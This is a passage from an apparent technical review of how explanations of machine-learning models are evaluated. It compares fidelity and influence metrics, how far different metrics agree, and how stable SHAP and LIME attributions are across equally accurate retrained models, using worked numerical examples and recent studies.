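Selbæk and Hammer applied the test to SHAP, LIME and two methods that produce curves directly. A partial dependence plot shows the model's average output when an analyst sets one feature to a given value throughout the data. Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots add up small changes, which avoids giving the model very unusual combinations of features. Across 13 tabular datasets, four kinds of model and 20 random splits of the data, SHAP had an average $R^2$ of 0.798, ALE 0.713, partial dependence 0.702 and LIME 0.540. Shuffling the values along each curve brought all four scores below zero, so the test responds to what the explanations contain. Fitting a weight for each feature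 raised LIME's score to 0.762. Its curves mostly had the right shapes but were too flat, because LIME shrinks its coefficients.

The test's usefulness depends on the prediction rule. SHAP scores always add up to the model's output minus its average output, however they are divided among the features. If the rule predicts the output for a new input by averaging the total SHAP scores of nearby training examples, an invented explanation with the right totals would do just as well, so the test would not measure the individual attributions.

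A low $R^2$ can also reflect interactions in the model rather than a poor explanation. If $f = x_1x_2$ and the two features are independent with a mean of zero, the average output is zero at every value of either feature, so no sum of one-feature curves can explain any of the output's variation. Selbæk and Hammer prove that, when features are independent, partial dependence curves give the best possible additive prediction, so whatever they miss is due to interactions. SHAP scored slightly worse than partial dependence in all five synthetic designs with independent features, but better on 12 of the 13 real datasets, where features are correlated. With correlated features, partial dependence no longer gives the upper limit on $R^2$ for additive predictions, which makes it harder to tell a poor explanation from a model with strong interactions.

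This test scores explanations on real inputs, without removing anything, so at that stage it avoids the out-of-distribution problem. But it can't detect some serious errors. Suppose income and savings are equal for every applicant, the model is $3x_1$, where $x_1$ is income, and an explanation attributes the whole output to savings. The savings curve will then reproduce the model's predictions perfectly, although changing savings has no effect on the model's output.

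### The argument over whether they are one property

The argument for treating influence and fidelity as one property is that a model is a function. Leaving aside the model's internal workings, an explanation can only be right or wrong about how the output responds to the input, and testing that requires changing the input. Tomsett and colleagues describe fidelity as agreement with how the model works, then restate it in the next sentence in terms of removing features. The infidelity metric also uses the same quantity as a deletion test, the fall in output after the input is altered.

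Fidelity and influence are also linked mathematically. Suppose that, for every group of features, the sum of their scores equals the fall in output when the group is removed. Removing the $k$ features with the highest scores then lowers the output at least as much as removing any other $k$ features, so an explanation with perfect fidelity in this sense gets the best possible deletion result at every step.

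The converse is false, as the four explanations with a deletion area of 0.7 show. Influence is the size of an effect, while fidelity is how closely the effect an explanation implies matches the one that occurs. For example, if a model's output depends very little on any feature, the accurate explanation scores every feature near zero. It has high fidelity, yet altering the features it ranks highest barely changes the output.

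Dividing influence by the largest fall that any explanation could have produced accounts for weak effects and is sensible practice, but it doesn't make influence and fidelity the same property. The adjusted measure still uses only the order of the scores, not their sizes. The link from fidelity to influence also requires the fall for any group to equal the sum of the individual falls, which happens only when the features don't interact. When they do interact, no set of scores predicts every fall correctly, and the explanation with the lowest infidelity may not identify the most influential group.

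### Comparisons, assessments and aggregation

Shanklin and colleagues offer a way to locate such differences precisely. They write a fidelity test as three choices. The analyst chooses a distribution $\nu$ of altered inputs to compare with the original, a rule $\ell$ that assesses the model's output on each one, and a rule $\mathcal{A}$ that combines the assessments into a single number:

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\,\big[\ell(\omega)\big],$$

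where $e$ is the explanation and $\omega$ a single comparison. They rewrote their eight criteria in this form and showed that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. Retraining tests such as ROAR fall outside the scheme, because they change the model as well as the input.

| Criterion | Altered input | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | $x - I$, for random $I$ | squared gap between predicted and observed fall | mean |
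| Faithfulness correlation | a random group of $n$ features set to baseline | observed fall, paired with the group's summed scores | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | named features removed | size of the fall | one comparison |
| Sufficiency | only named features kept | how little the output falls | one comparison |

The table clarifies the distinction between influence and fidelity by showing that their tests use the explanation differently. In comprehensiveness, the explanation determines only which input the analyst tries, and a large fall in the output is good whatever the scores were. In infidelity, the analyst can choose the alterations without looking at the explanation, and its scores are used to predict how the output should change.

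Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can reverse each other's rankings, using an artificial model with four features. Each feature is either present or absent, and the output is 20 when all four are present. Removing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Removing features 1 and 2 together lowers it by 14, and removing 3 and 4 together lowers it by 19. Features 3 and 4 back each other up, so removing either one has little effect, but removing both eliminates almost all of the output.

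Infidelity is computed here by removing one feature at a time. The other two criteria use the two features with the highest scores.

| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(12, 3, 2, 1)$ | 1 and 2 | 0 | 14 | 19 |
| $(2, 4, 3, 1)$ | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 15 | 13 |
| $(2, 1, 4, 3)$ | 3 and 4 | 28 | 19 | 14 |

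Infidelity and comprehensiveness rank the top and bottom rows in opposite orders. The scores $(12, 3, 2, 1)$ match the four individual falls exactly, so their infidelity is 0. The scores $(2, 1, 4, 3)$ differ from those falls by 10, 2, 2 and 2, so their infidelity, the mean of the squared gaps, is 28. But $(2, 1, 4, 3)$ does better on comprehensiveness. Removing its two highest-scoring features, 3 and 4, lowers the output by 19, while removing features 1 and 2, which score highest in $(12, 3, 2, 1)$, lowers it by only 14. Sufficiency ranks the middle row first, so no two of the three criteria agree on the best explanation.

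The reversal is only partly due to one test removing single features and the other removing pairs. If the analyst computes infidelity over all six pairs, $(12, 3, 2, 1)$ still has a lower value than $(2, 1, 4, 3)$. The second explanation is more accurate for features 3 and 4 together, where it predicts a fall of 7 and the first predicts 3. But its errors on pairs that include feature 1 outweigh this advantage, because it gives that feature a score of 2 when removing it causes a fall of 12. Comprehensiveness doesn't include this error, because feature 1 isn't one of the two features that the explanation names.

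Shanklin and colleagues give three possible reasons why fidelity tests produce conflicting results: researchers may have rival ideas of what fidelity is, they may share an idea but make it precise in different ways, or they may be measuring the same quantity with error. They argue for the second, because every criterion they rewrote checks an explanation against the model's outputs. Their argument is persuasive for the criteria in their table. It also means each side of the argument over influence and fidelity is partly right, since the tests share a standard of accuracy but apply it to different statements. How much this matters in practice depends on whether the tests give conflicting results for real explanations.

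### How far fidelity metrics agree in practice

Early evidence suggested that fidelity metrics hardly agree with one another. Tomsett and colleagues trained one image network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and applied four attribution methods and an edge detector to 10,000 test images. One metric, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), was the average fall in the network's output as they removed the 100 highest-scored pixels in order. Another, faithfulness, was the correlation between the scores of 100 randomly chosen pixels and the fall in output when they altered each pixel alone. Across images, the correlation between these two metrics ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for plain gradients.

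They also computed AOPC with the lowest-scored pixels removed first, where a small fall in the network's confidence is good. This version correlated positively with the usual one for every method, by as much as 0.77 for SHAP. Since a high value is good in the usual version and bad in this one, the positive correlation is a sign that the two disagree. The likely reason is that the network's confidence falls easily on some images whichever pixels are removed, so both versions partly depend on the image itself.

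Tomsett and colleagues concluded that the metrics were not necessarily measuring the same concept. A simpler possibility, given their reliability figures, is that the metrics are too noisy to correlate strongly even if they measure the same quantity. They treated each image as a rater that ranks the attribution methods, an analogy that *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) later adopted, and computed Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if all raters agree and 0 if their rankings are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any metric was 0.48, and for faithfulness it was never above 0.18. Altering one pixel in a thousand probably changes the output so little that the correlation used to measure faithfulness is mostly noise.

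Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, found much more agreement between metrics. They applied 13 attribution methods to four language and document models on eight datasets of scanned documents, and scored the results with 17 metrics, nine of them for faithfulness. They grouped the input into whole words and image patches before removing anything. They then correlated the metrics' rankings of the attribution methods across all the datasets and models. Five metrics were strongly correlated with each other: AOPC, the area between the two AOPC curves, sufficiency, faithfulness correlation and the single-feature metric that Tomsett and colleagues had used.

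The same two metrics barely correlated on pixels but correlated well on words and patches. Larger units have larger effects on the output, and averaging over a dataset removes much of the noise from individual examples. The strongly correlated group includes tests of both influence and correspondence, which is the best practical evidence here for the one-property view.

But the study's design makes that evidence weaker than it looks in two ways. Metrics can agree on which method is best on average and still disagree about a single explanation, which is what a rejected loan applicant receives. Saifullah and colleagues also used the same baselines to compute and test the attributions, so a method suited to those baselines could do well on several metrics at once. Occlusion, which scores features by removing them, ranked as the most faithful method overall.

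For each combination of dataset, model and data split, Selbæk and Hammer ranked their four explanation methods by how well the methods rebuilt the model's predictions, then by each of five established metrics. Averaged over 1,040 combinations, the first ranking had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the ranking by faithfulness correlation and 0.43 with the ranking by infidelity. The correlation was almost zero for input stability and for two measures of how far the scores concentrate on a few features.

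Pooling all the results instead raised the correlation to 0.63 for faithfulness correlation and lowered it to 0.12 for infidelity. The drop is probably due more to units than to fidelity. Infidelity is in squared units of output, so a model that predicts large numbers will have a larger infidelity than one that predicts probabilities, whereas $R^2$ and correlations have no units. The figures for single combinations are the better guide for choosing a method, and they show moderate agreement between tests that work in very different ways.

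### Unreliable, or measuring something else?

A low correlation between two metrics can mean that at least one is noisy or that they measure different quantities. Drawing more alterations or testing more inputs reduces noise, but it would not remove the reversals in the four-feature example, where every number is exact. An analyst who gets conflicting results should increase the sample before concluding that the metrics measure different quantities.

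Some metrics fail even with plenty of data. In *DocXEval*, the monotonicity metric is 1 if the output rises at every step as the analyst restores features from the lowest score to the highest, and 0 otherwise. Even a tiny dip gives a 0, and most explanations scored 0, so the metric hardly distinguished between methods. Infidelity was almost identical for every method except the two based on attention, and it didn't correlate with the other fidelity metrics. Saifullah and colleagues judged both metrics unreliable.

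That judgement applies to one version of infidelity, which replaces the input with a baseline plus random noise and alters raw inputs instead of whole words and patches. They also tested Sensitivity-N, a version of infidelity that sets a random group of features to the baseline and compares the fall in the model's output with the group's summed scores. Sensitivity-N had moderate correlations of around 0.5 to 0.65 with other fidelity metrics, so the squared gap is not the problem. The noise or the finer units may be responsible. The treatment of scores may also be responsible, because Sensitivity-N adds them up as contributions, while the noisy version treats them as slopes and multiplies each by the size of the alteration.

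Selbæk and Hammer tested metrics against a known answer by damaging explanations. They added increasing amounts of noise to the curves, or shuffled the values along each curve, and recorded how often each metric ranked the intact explanation above the damaged one, which would happen half the time by chance.

| Metric | Slight noise | Heavy noise | Shuffled values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94% | 99% | 100% |
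| Rebuilding predictions | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Input stability (max-sensitivity) | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 76% | 96% | 35% |
| Sparseness | 37% | 36% | 29% |
| Complexity | 34% | 34% | 28% |

Infidelity ranked the shuffled explanation higher about two times in three. Selbæk and Hammer argue that this is because shuffling leaves the sizes of the effects unchanged, and infidelity with small random alterations largely tests their size. The problem of units could also explain the result. Their attributions are contributions, and they don't mention converting them to slopes. A feature at its average value can have a contribution near zero even if the output depends on it steeply, so small alterations would produce large errors even for an accurate explanation. If so, the result is more a warning about how researchers apply infidelity than evidence about the measure itself.

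Sparseness and complexity fail differently, because they were wrong more often than not at every level of damage, which is too consistent to be noise. Both measure how concentrated the attribution scores are on a few features, and damage often increases concentration by inflating a few scores at random. They may be good measures of brevity, but a high score on either measure is not evidence that an explanation is accurate.

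Passing the test doesn't prove that a metric measures fidelity either. Max-sensitivity, the largest change in an explanation when the input changes slightly, identified the intact explanation 96% of the time, presumably because damaged curves are jagged. But Yeh and colleagues point out that an explanation that gave every input the same scores would have a perfect max-sensitivity, whatever the model did.

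## How much do attributions change across models trained on the same task?

When income and savings are equal for every applicant, the lender's models $3x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 3x_2$ make the same predictions, as would a model with any other pair of weights that adds up to 4. Real datasets rarely contain exact copies of a feature, but they often allow many models that perform about equally well. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. If $L(f)$ is a model's error on held-out data and $L^*$ is the lowest error that any model of the chosen type achieves, the set is

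$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \{f : L(f) \le L^* + \epsilon\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance, such as one percentage point.

Nobody can list the whole set for a neural network, so researchers sample it by training more models. They can change the random seed, the training sample, a setting such as regularisation strength, the network architecture, or the model family, for example from decision trees to a linear model. Each kind of change samples a different part of the set, and a hundred networks that differ only in their seeds may all be similar.

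### Measuring agreement between explanations

Most studies compare explanations in pairs. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two explanations put the features in the same order and −1 if the orders are reversed. Top-$k$ overlap is the fraction of the $k$ highest-scored features that the two explanations share. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list, so two top-three lists that share two features have an overlap of 0.67 but a Jaccard index of 0.5. Sign agreement is the fraction of features to which both explanations give the same sign. Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two vectors of scores and ignores their size.

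Suppose one model's scores for income, savings, credit history and age are $(0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05)$. The table compares them with three possible sets of scores from a second model.

| Second model's scores | Rank correlation | Top-1 overlap | Top-2 overlap | Sign agreement | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.30, 0.50, 0.15, 0.05)$ | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| $(0.50, 0.30, 0.05, 0.15)$ | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
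| $(0.50, 0.30, 0.15, -0.05)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The rank correlation is 0.8 in the first two rows, but the main reason given to a rejected applicant would differ between the two models only in the first. In the third row, the rank correlation is perfect even though age counts slightly for the applicant under one model and slightly against under the other.

With many models, a researcher can also assess each feature separately by its signal-to-noise ratio, the size of its mean score across models divided by the standard deviation:

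$$\text{SNR}_i = \frac{|\bar{\phi}_i|}{s_i}.$$

If the scores follow a normal distribution, a ratio of 2 means that about 2% of models give the feature the opposite sign from the average. At a ratio of 0.5, about 31% do.

DFKI's catalogue also describes an indirect comparison, in which an analyst uses an explanation of one model to run a perturbation test on another. The explanation $(3, 1)$ for the lender's model $3x_1 + x_2$ ranks income highest, so the test removes it first. On $x_1 + 3x_2$, removing income lowers the output by only 1, whereas removing savings would lower it by 3.

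### Models trained on different folds

In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) developed a procedure for comparing explanations across image classifiers. It is based on the idea that an image's explanation should not depend much on whether the image was in the training data.

1. Divide the dataset at random into $k$ parts, called folds. Fel and colleagues used five.
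2. For each fold, train a model on all the data except that fold, and check that the models have similar accuracy.
3. Explain each image with the model that did not train on it, and with each of the other models, which did.
4. Measure the distance $\delta$ between the first explanation and each of the others. Fel and colleagues used 1 minus the absolute value of the rank correlation.
5. Put the distance in a group $S^=$ if both models classified the image correctly, or in a group $S^{\neq}$ if only one did. Discard it if both were wrong.

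Mean generalizability, or MeGe, is high when models that are both right give similar explanations:

$$\text{MeGe} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{mean}(S^=)}.$$

Relative consistency, or ReCo, tests whether explanations differ more when only one of the models is right. It looks for the threshold $\gamma$ that best separates the two groups of distances:

$$\text{ReCo} = \max_{\gamma}\left[\frac{|\{\delta \in S^= : \delta \le \gamma\}|}{|S^=|} + \frac{|\{\delta \in S^{\neq} : \delta > \gamma\}|}{|S^{\neq}|}\right] - 1.$$

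This follows the usual definition of balanced accuracy, which Fel and colleagues say they maximise, although their printed formula has different denominators. A ReCo score of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. Suppose the distances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 when both models are right, and 0.4 and 0.6 when only one is. The mean of the first group is 0.25, so MeGe is 0.8. With a threshold of 0.2, three of the four distances in the first group are at or below the threshold and both in the second group are above it, so ReCo is 0.75.

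MeGe and ReCo are most useful together, because an explanation method that didn't depend on the model and always produced the same heat map for an image would have a perfect MeGe of 1 but a ReCo of 0. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input, including integrated gradients, have a milder form of this problem. The image is the same for every model, so multiplying by it makes the heat maps more alike regardless of how the models behave.

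Fel and colleagues then compared MeGe and ReCo with fidelity. They damaged some networks by adding noise to 5%, 10% or 30% of the layers, and others by training them on data with the same percentages of wrong labels. Both scores fell as the damage increased. Faithfulness correlation, the fidelity measure from Bhatt and colleagues, hardly changed, which makes sense because an explanation can accurately describe a badly trained network.

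This is early evidence that fidelity and cross-model stability are different properties, but it comes from changing the models while keeping the explanation methods the same. Comparing the methods on undamaged networks gives less reason to treat the two as different. RISE scored higher than SmoothGrad on fidelity (0.67 against 0.48), on MeGe (0.66 against 0.36) and on ReCo (0.59 against 0.02).

The MeGe figures are useful only for ranking methods. The distance is 1 minus an absolute correlation, so it can't exceed 1, and MeGe should never be below 0.5. Some reported values are lower, so Fel and colleagues must have scaled something differently from the formula they give. Taking the absolute value also gives two heat maps with exactly opposite rankings a distance of zero.

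ReCo depends on a more doubtful assumption, that different predictions need different explanations. Two lenders could compute the same score, $3x_1 + x_2$, from income ($x_1$) and savings ($x_2$) but set different cut-offs for approval. An applicant with a score of 4 might then get a loan from only one of them, even though income and savings contributed the same amounts to both scores. ReCo would penalise an attribution method for correctly giving the same explanation in both cases.

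### Noise from the explanation method

RISE computes its heat maps from randomly generated masks, so two of its heat maps would differ a little even if they came from the same model. Anyone who wants to know how much the models disagree has to measure this estimator noise first. If each model's explanation uses fresh random draws, the variance of a feature's score across retrained models has two parts:

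$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}.$$

Suppose a feature's score has a standard deviation of 0.10 across retrained models, each explained once, and 0.08 across repeated explanations of a single model. The variances are 0.0100 and 0.0064, so differences between the models account for only 0.0036, a standard deviation of 0.06. Averaging $R$ explanations of each model divides the variance from repeated explanations by $R$.

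Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured the two sources separately for five model types on four tabular datasets. SHAP fills in absent features from a background sample, and they used 100 examples, a common size in the official tutorials. They first kept the trained model fixed and drew the background sample with five different seeds. They then retrained the model with different seeds and kept the explainer's settings fixed.

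On the two small datasets, with 392 and 988 rows, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP on the same model did. On the two large datasets, with about 45,000 rows each, rerunning SHAP changed them more. A researcher who retrained a model on one of the large datasets and ran SHAP once on each version could easily mistake noise in the SHAP estimates for disagreement between the models.

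The noise can affect even the most important feature. On Give Me Some Credit, a large loan dataset, Hwang and colleagues explained a transformer network and found that the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs for the same applicant. On the two small datasets, the top feature stayed the same in about 96–97% of runs. The Euclidean distances between the score vectors did not reveal the changes in the top feature. Almost none exceeded a benchmark that Hwang and colleagues computed from randomly generated scores, probably because several features had nearly equal scores and a tiny change was enough to reorder them.

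Reducing the noise can change what the explanation measures. When Hwang and colleagues summarised the background data by cluster centres instead of sampling it, repeated runs agreed much better. But on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features in 78–90% of these explanations differed from those obtained with the full background by more than a random-ranking benchmark. The cluster centres are a different baseline, so SHAP was estimating different values.

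The background sample may not account for all of the noise in their experiment. Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP they mainly used, can also choose at random which subsets of features to evaluate, and their seeds did not fully control that choice.

### Random seeds

A single seed usually controls several sources of randomness. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated three of them: the network's initial weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. For each dataset and batch size, they trained 100 networks for each source, varying only that source, and another 100 varying all three.

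The study included only networks whose accuracy was within a set tolerance, between 0.1 and 3 percentage points, of the best network's. It measured the top-$k$ overlap between attributions for pairs of networks that predicted the same class. The four attribution methods were plain gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer. None of these methods uses random sampling in its standard form, so estimator noise should have little effect on the comparison.

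On the three tabular datasets, different initial weights generally produced the lowest overlap. Varying all three sources together gave about the same result as varying the initial weights alone. Networks that started from the same weights agreed more, even when they saw the examples in a different order.

The number of good models was a poor guide to how much they disagreed. On the tabular data, varying the initial weights spread out the networks' accuracy, so fewer came close enough to the best to be in the Rashomon set. But those few disagreed more, in both predictions and explanations, than the larger sets from the other two sources. On the image datasets, widening the tolerance let in many more networks but hardly changed the overlap.

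The differences between the sources of randomness were also smaller for images. Apicella and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may learn similar visual features from any starting point. They couldn't test this, because they used one type of network for all the tables and another for all the images. They also suggest that chance agreement may be part of the reason, because the top 10% of a small colour photograph contains about 307 values, while in a table it may contain only a few. The first may be the better explanation, because chance can't explain higher average agreement. Two random rankings share a tenth of their top tenth on average, however many features there are.

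### Regularisation and the training sample

Explanations can differ between equally accurate models even when nothing in the training is random. L2-regularised logistic regression, a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights, has a single best solution for a given dataset and penalty. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) used this type of model to isolate the effect of penalty strength. Bensmail fitted 10,000 models to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes, one for each of 100 penalty strengths on each of 100 train–test splits, and explained them with SHAP and LIME. SHAP has no estimator noise for this kind of model, so any difference between SHAP explanations within a split was due to the penalty.

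Strongly and weakly regularised models differed by only 0.21 percentage points in mean accuracy, but different genes ranked highest. LIME placed the gene HMGCS2 in the top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits for strongly regularised models, and in none for weakly regularised ones. It placed CCK in the top 50 in 2 splits for strongly regularised models and 87 for weakly regularised ones. A biologist could not use the models' accuracy to decide which of the two genes to study.

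Bensmail's method, EvoXplain, uses a clustering algorithm to test whether such explanations fall into a few clear groups, which would let a researcher report one from each. It found two groups in every split with LIME, but with SHAP it found two in 19 splits, three in 56 and four or more in 25. Bensmail concludes that the explanations change gradually as the penalty weakens and that the algorithm is dividing a continuous range, and declines to give a number of groups.

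Averaging explanations over models is a common remedy, but it can hide an arbitrary choice of which models to average. Bensmail simulated 350 analysts who each averaged the explanations from models trained with a range of penalties and reported the top 50 genes. The typical list shared 41 genes with the list from the closest single model. Which model was closest depended largely on where the analyst had centred the range (rank correlation 0.92). None of 50 simulated lists from a conventional range included HMGCS2.

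Changing the training sample had a larger effect in another of Bensmail's experiments, which reconstructed a published biomarker workflow and refitted it on 20 resamples of its patients. The closest refit contained only 23 of the 50 genes in the averaged list, and none of the 50 appeared in all 20 refits. Computing every refit's attributions on the same patients did not restore agreement, so the models themselves must have differed.

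### Model families

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) compared four tree-based models with logistic regression on 24 datasets, using only test cases for which all five models predicted the same class. Across 93,510 comparisons of SHAP scores, the average rank correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. In a dataset on adult incomes, marital status, relationship and occupation were consistently the main features in explanations of the boosted-tree model XGBoost. For logistic regression, the main features were education, sex and age, so only its explanations would alert an auditor looking for sex discrimination.

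We should expect some difference between the attributions of linear and tree-based models. In a linear model, the SHAP score of a feature is its weight times its distance from the mean, $w_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$, so the score for income can't depend on savings. In a tree-based model, income can matter more when savings are low.

A further experiment added neural networks:

| Pair of models | Mean rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
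|---|---|---|
| Two linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree-based | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree-based | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Thackshanaramana B argues that attributions differ mainly because models come from different families. The table supports this for linear and tree-based models, but attributions from two neural networks differ almost as much as those from models in different families.

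The evidence for a causal claim has other weaknesses. The main study used an exact SHAP algorithm for the trees and a sampling version for logistic regression, so every comparison across families also compared different estimators. Thackshanaramana B checked for estimator noise only with the exact algorithm, which has none. When LIME was used to explain all the models on five of the datasets, the gap between the two kinds of pair shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana B attributes this to LIME's linear approximation, but the mismatched SHAP estimators could also have contributed.

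Thackshanaramana B retrained XGBoost with different seeds on identical data to rule out randomness in training, but changing the seed probably produced identical models. As Bensmail points out, boosted trees are deterministic unless each tree sees a random subset of the rows or columns, and XGBoost uses all of them by default. That would explain why the explanations had a rank correlation of exactly 1.000 with no variation. Thackshanaramana B instead takes this result as proof that training randomness explains none of the gap.

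Two models count as making the same prediction here if both reject an applicant, even if one puts the probability of default at 51% and the other at 99%. Exact SHAP values depend only on a model's outputs and the background data, so two models that computed the same function would get the same scores even if they belonged to different model families. The models in this study shared class labels but computed different functions, and logistic regression was on average 3.5 percentage points less accurate than XGBoost.

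Thackshanaramana B also proposes a reliability score for individual predictions, the average rank correlation between the attributions of all pairs of models that make the same prediction. When four models had a score above 0.7, a fifth model's attributions agreed with theirs 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the score was below 0.5. The score can identify predictions for which another model's attributions would probably differ, even if the causes of disagreement are uncertain.

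### Network architectures

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, compared explanations within and between architectures. They took six pretrained image networks, kept their weights fixed, and trained a small network on top of each to predict people's authenticity ratings of 1,367 AI-generated images. They repeated the training ten times per architecture, with different seeds and training samples, then produced heat maps with Grad-CAM, LIME and a method that masks patches of pixels.

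Heat maps were typically stable within an architecture, especially for EfficientNetB3 and Barlow Twins. Agreement between architectures was generally weak, even when the networks predicted the ratings about equally well. Before comparing architectures, Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged each one's ten maps where they could. This should remove much of the variation due to seeds, so noise is unlikely to be the main cause of the weak agreement.

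The stability within an architecture is less surprising because all ten versions used the same fixed visual features and differed only in how they combined them. Networks trained from scratch would probably have agreed less. Networks with similar accuracy can also have learned different things. People's ratings of authenticity and image quality correlated at 0.84, and the two VGG networks predicted authenticity mainly by tracking quality.

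Elangovan and Ting's chest X-ray experiment, in which InceptionV3 and DenseNet201 swapped ranks when the attribution method changed, is a weaker test of cross-model stability. It compares each network at epochs 8 and 19 of a single training run, so the later version is the earlier one after more training. The results also depend on the similarity measure. The main measure was intersection over union (IoU), the area that both maps highlight divided by the area that either highlights. Elangovan and Ting also reported the ordinary correlation between the two maps.

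| Network | LayerCAM: IoU | LayerCAM: correlation | Grad-CAM++: IoU | Grad-CAM++: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 | 0.643 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.506 |

Measuring stability by correlation instead of IoU reverses the ranking of the three networks for each attribution method, moving ResNet50V2 from least to most stable. This reversal is a larger change than the one Elangovan and Ting emphasise.

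The size of the highlighted area may explain part of this. Two random maps that each cover half an image have an IoU of about 0.33, and two that each cover nine tenths have an IoU of about 0.82, so a high IoU may simply reflect that both maps highlight most of the image. If a map shrinks to half its size during training, its IoU with the earlier map can't exceed 0.5, even if it stays centred on the same spot. ResNet50V2's Grad-CAM++ maps became much more concentrated between the two stages. A stability figure should therefore come with the attribution method, the similarity measure and the agreement expected by chance.

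### When explanations stay the same

Some models give nearly the same explanation each time they are retrained. Bensmail trained boosted trees on the tumour data with different seeds, using random subsets of rows and columns so that the seeds produced different models. The explanations still clustered around a single one. Most of the deep networks trained on the same data also agreed, but a minority gave scores pointing in the opposite direction. The absolute correlation that Fel and colleagues used would hide such a reversal.

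Stability can also vary between features within the same explanation. The genes HMGCS2 and CCK moved in and out of the top 50 as the penalty changed, while MMP13, CST1 and C5orf46 were in the top 50 at both ends of the penalty range in all 100 splits. A single similarity figure for the whole list would not show this difference. A biologist could rely on those three genes as a description of the models, whichever penalty they used.

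Explanations seem to be more stable when models share a starting point, either the same initial weights, as in the experiments by Apicella and colleagues, or the same fixed visual features, as in those by Re Depaolini and Hasson. They also seem to be more stable when there are clear gaps between the top features' scores, because small changes then can't reorder them. Correlated features make explanations less stable, since a model can use one in place of another.

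Constraining the model can help too. Fel and colleagues trained 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can't change by more than the input does, on small photographs. These networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones, but ReCo rose from 0.15 to 0.81 for plain gradients and from 0.15 to 0.90 for SmoothGrad. It rose only from 0.64 to 0.67 for Grad-CAM, and fell from 0.49 to 0.24 for Grad-CAM++. The constraint bounds the gradient with respect to the input, which may be why the methods that use that gradient directly gained the most.

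## Do the three measures agree when applied to the same explanations?

Suppose income ($x_1$) and savings ($x_2$) are equal for every applicant, and a lender has three models: $f = 4x_1$, $g = 4x_2$ and $h = 2x_1 + 2x_2$. Each applicant gets the same score from all three. For the applicant $(1, 1)$ and a baseline of zero, the correct attributions are $(4, 0)$ for $f$, $(0, 4)$ for $g$ and $(2, 2)$ for $h$. The table compares these attributions with three other ways of explaining the models. The error is the infidelity when the analyst removes one feature at a time.

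| Scores for $f$, $g$ and $h$ | Fall after deleting the top feature | Error | Same for all models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(4,0)$, $(0,4)$, $(2,2)$: correct | 4, 4, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | no |
| $(8,0)$, $(0,8)$, $(4,4)$: doubled | 4, 4, 2 | 8, 8, 4 | no |
| $(2,2)$ for every model: average | 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 0 | yes |
| $(4,0)$ for every model | 4, 0, 2 | 0, 16, 4 | yes |

Where two scores tie, the fall is the average for the two possible choices.

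The correct attributions have no error, but those for $f$ and $g$ rank the features in opposite orders. Deleting the top feature lowers $f$ by 4 but $h$ by only 2, so two equally accurate explanations can differ in influence. Doubling the scores does not change these drops, but it raises the error for $f$ from 0 to 8. Using the average of the correct attributions, $(2, 2)$, for every model is perfectly stable but gives an error of 4 for each of $f$ and $g$. The explanation in the last row is equally stable and has no error for $f$, but its top feature has no effect on $g$.

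Good scores on two of the measures don't guarantee a good score on the third. The correct attributions have perfect fidelity and the greatest possible influence for each model, but they aren't stable. If retraining always produced $f$, the doubled scores $(8, 0)$ would be stable and have the greatest possible influence, but their error would still be 8. If a training procedure always divided a total weight of 4 evenly among 40 features that are always equal, the correct attributions would have perfect fidelity and never change, but deleting the top feature would lower the output by only 0.1.

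Low influence is a fairer criticism when features interact than in that last case, where no explanation could have done better. With interactions, scores that match the effect of removing each feature alone can still miss the most influential pair, as $(12, 3, 2, 1)$ did in Shanklin and colleagues' four-feature model. Those scores would also be stable if retraining always reproduced the model. But the measures are not completely independent, because scores that are exact for every group of features always give the best deletion order.

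These examples show what is possible, but not what usually happens with trained models. Four studies from 2026 each scored the same explanations in more than one way.

### Large effects from different genes

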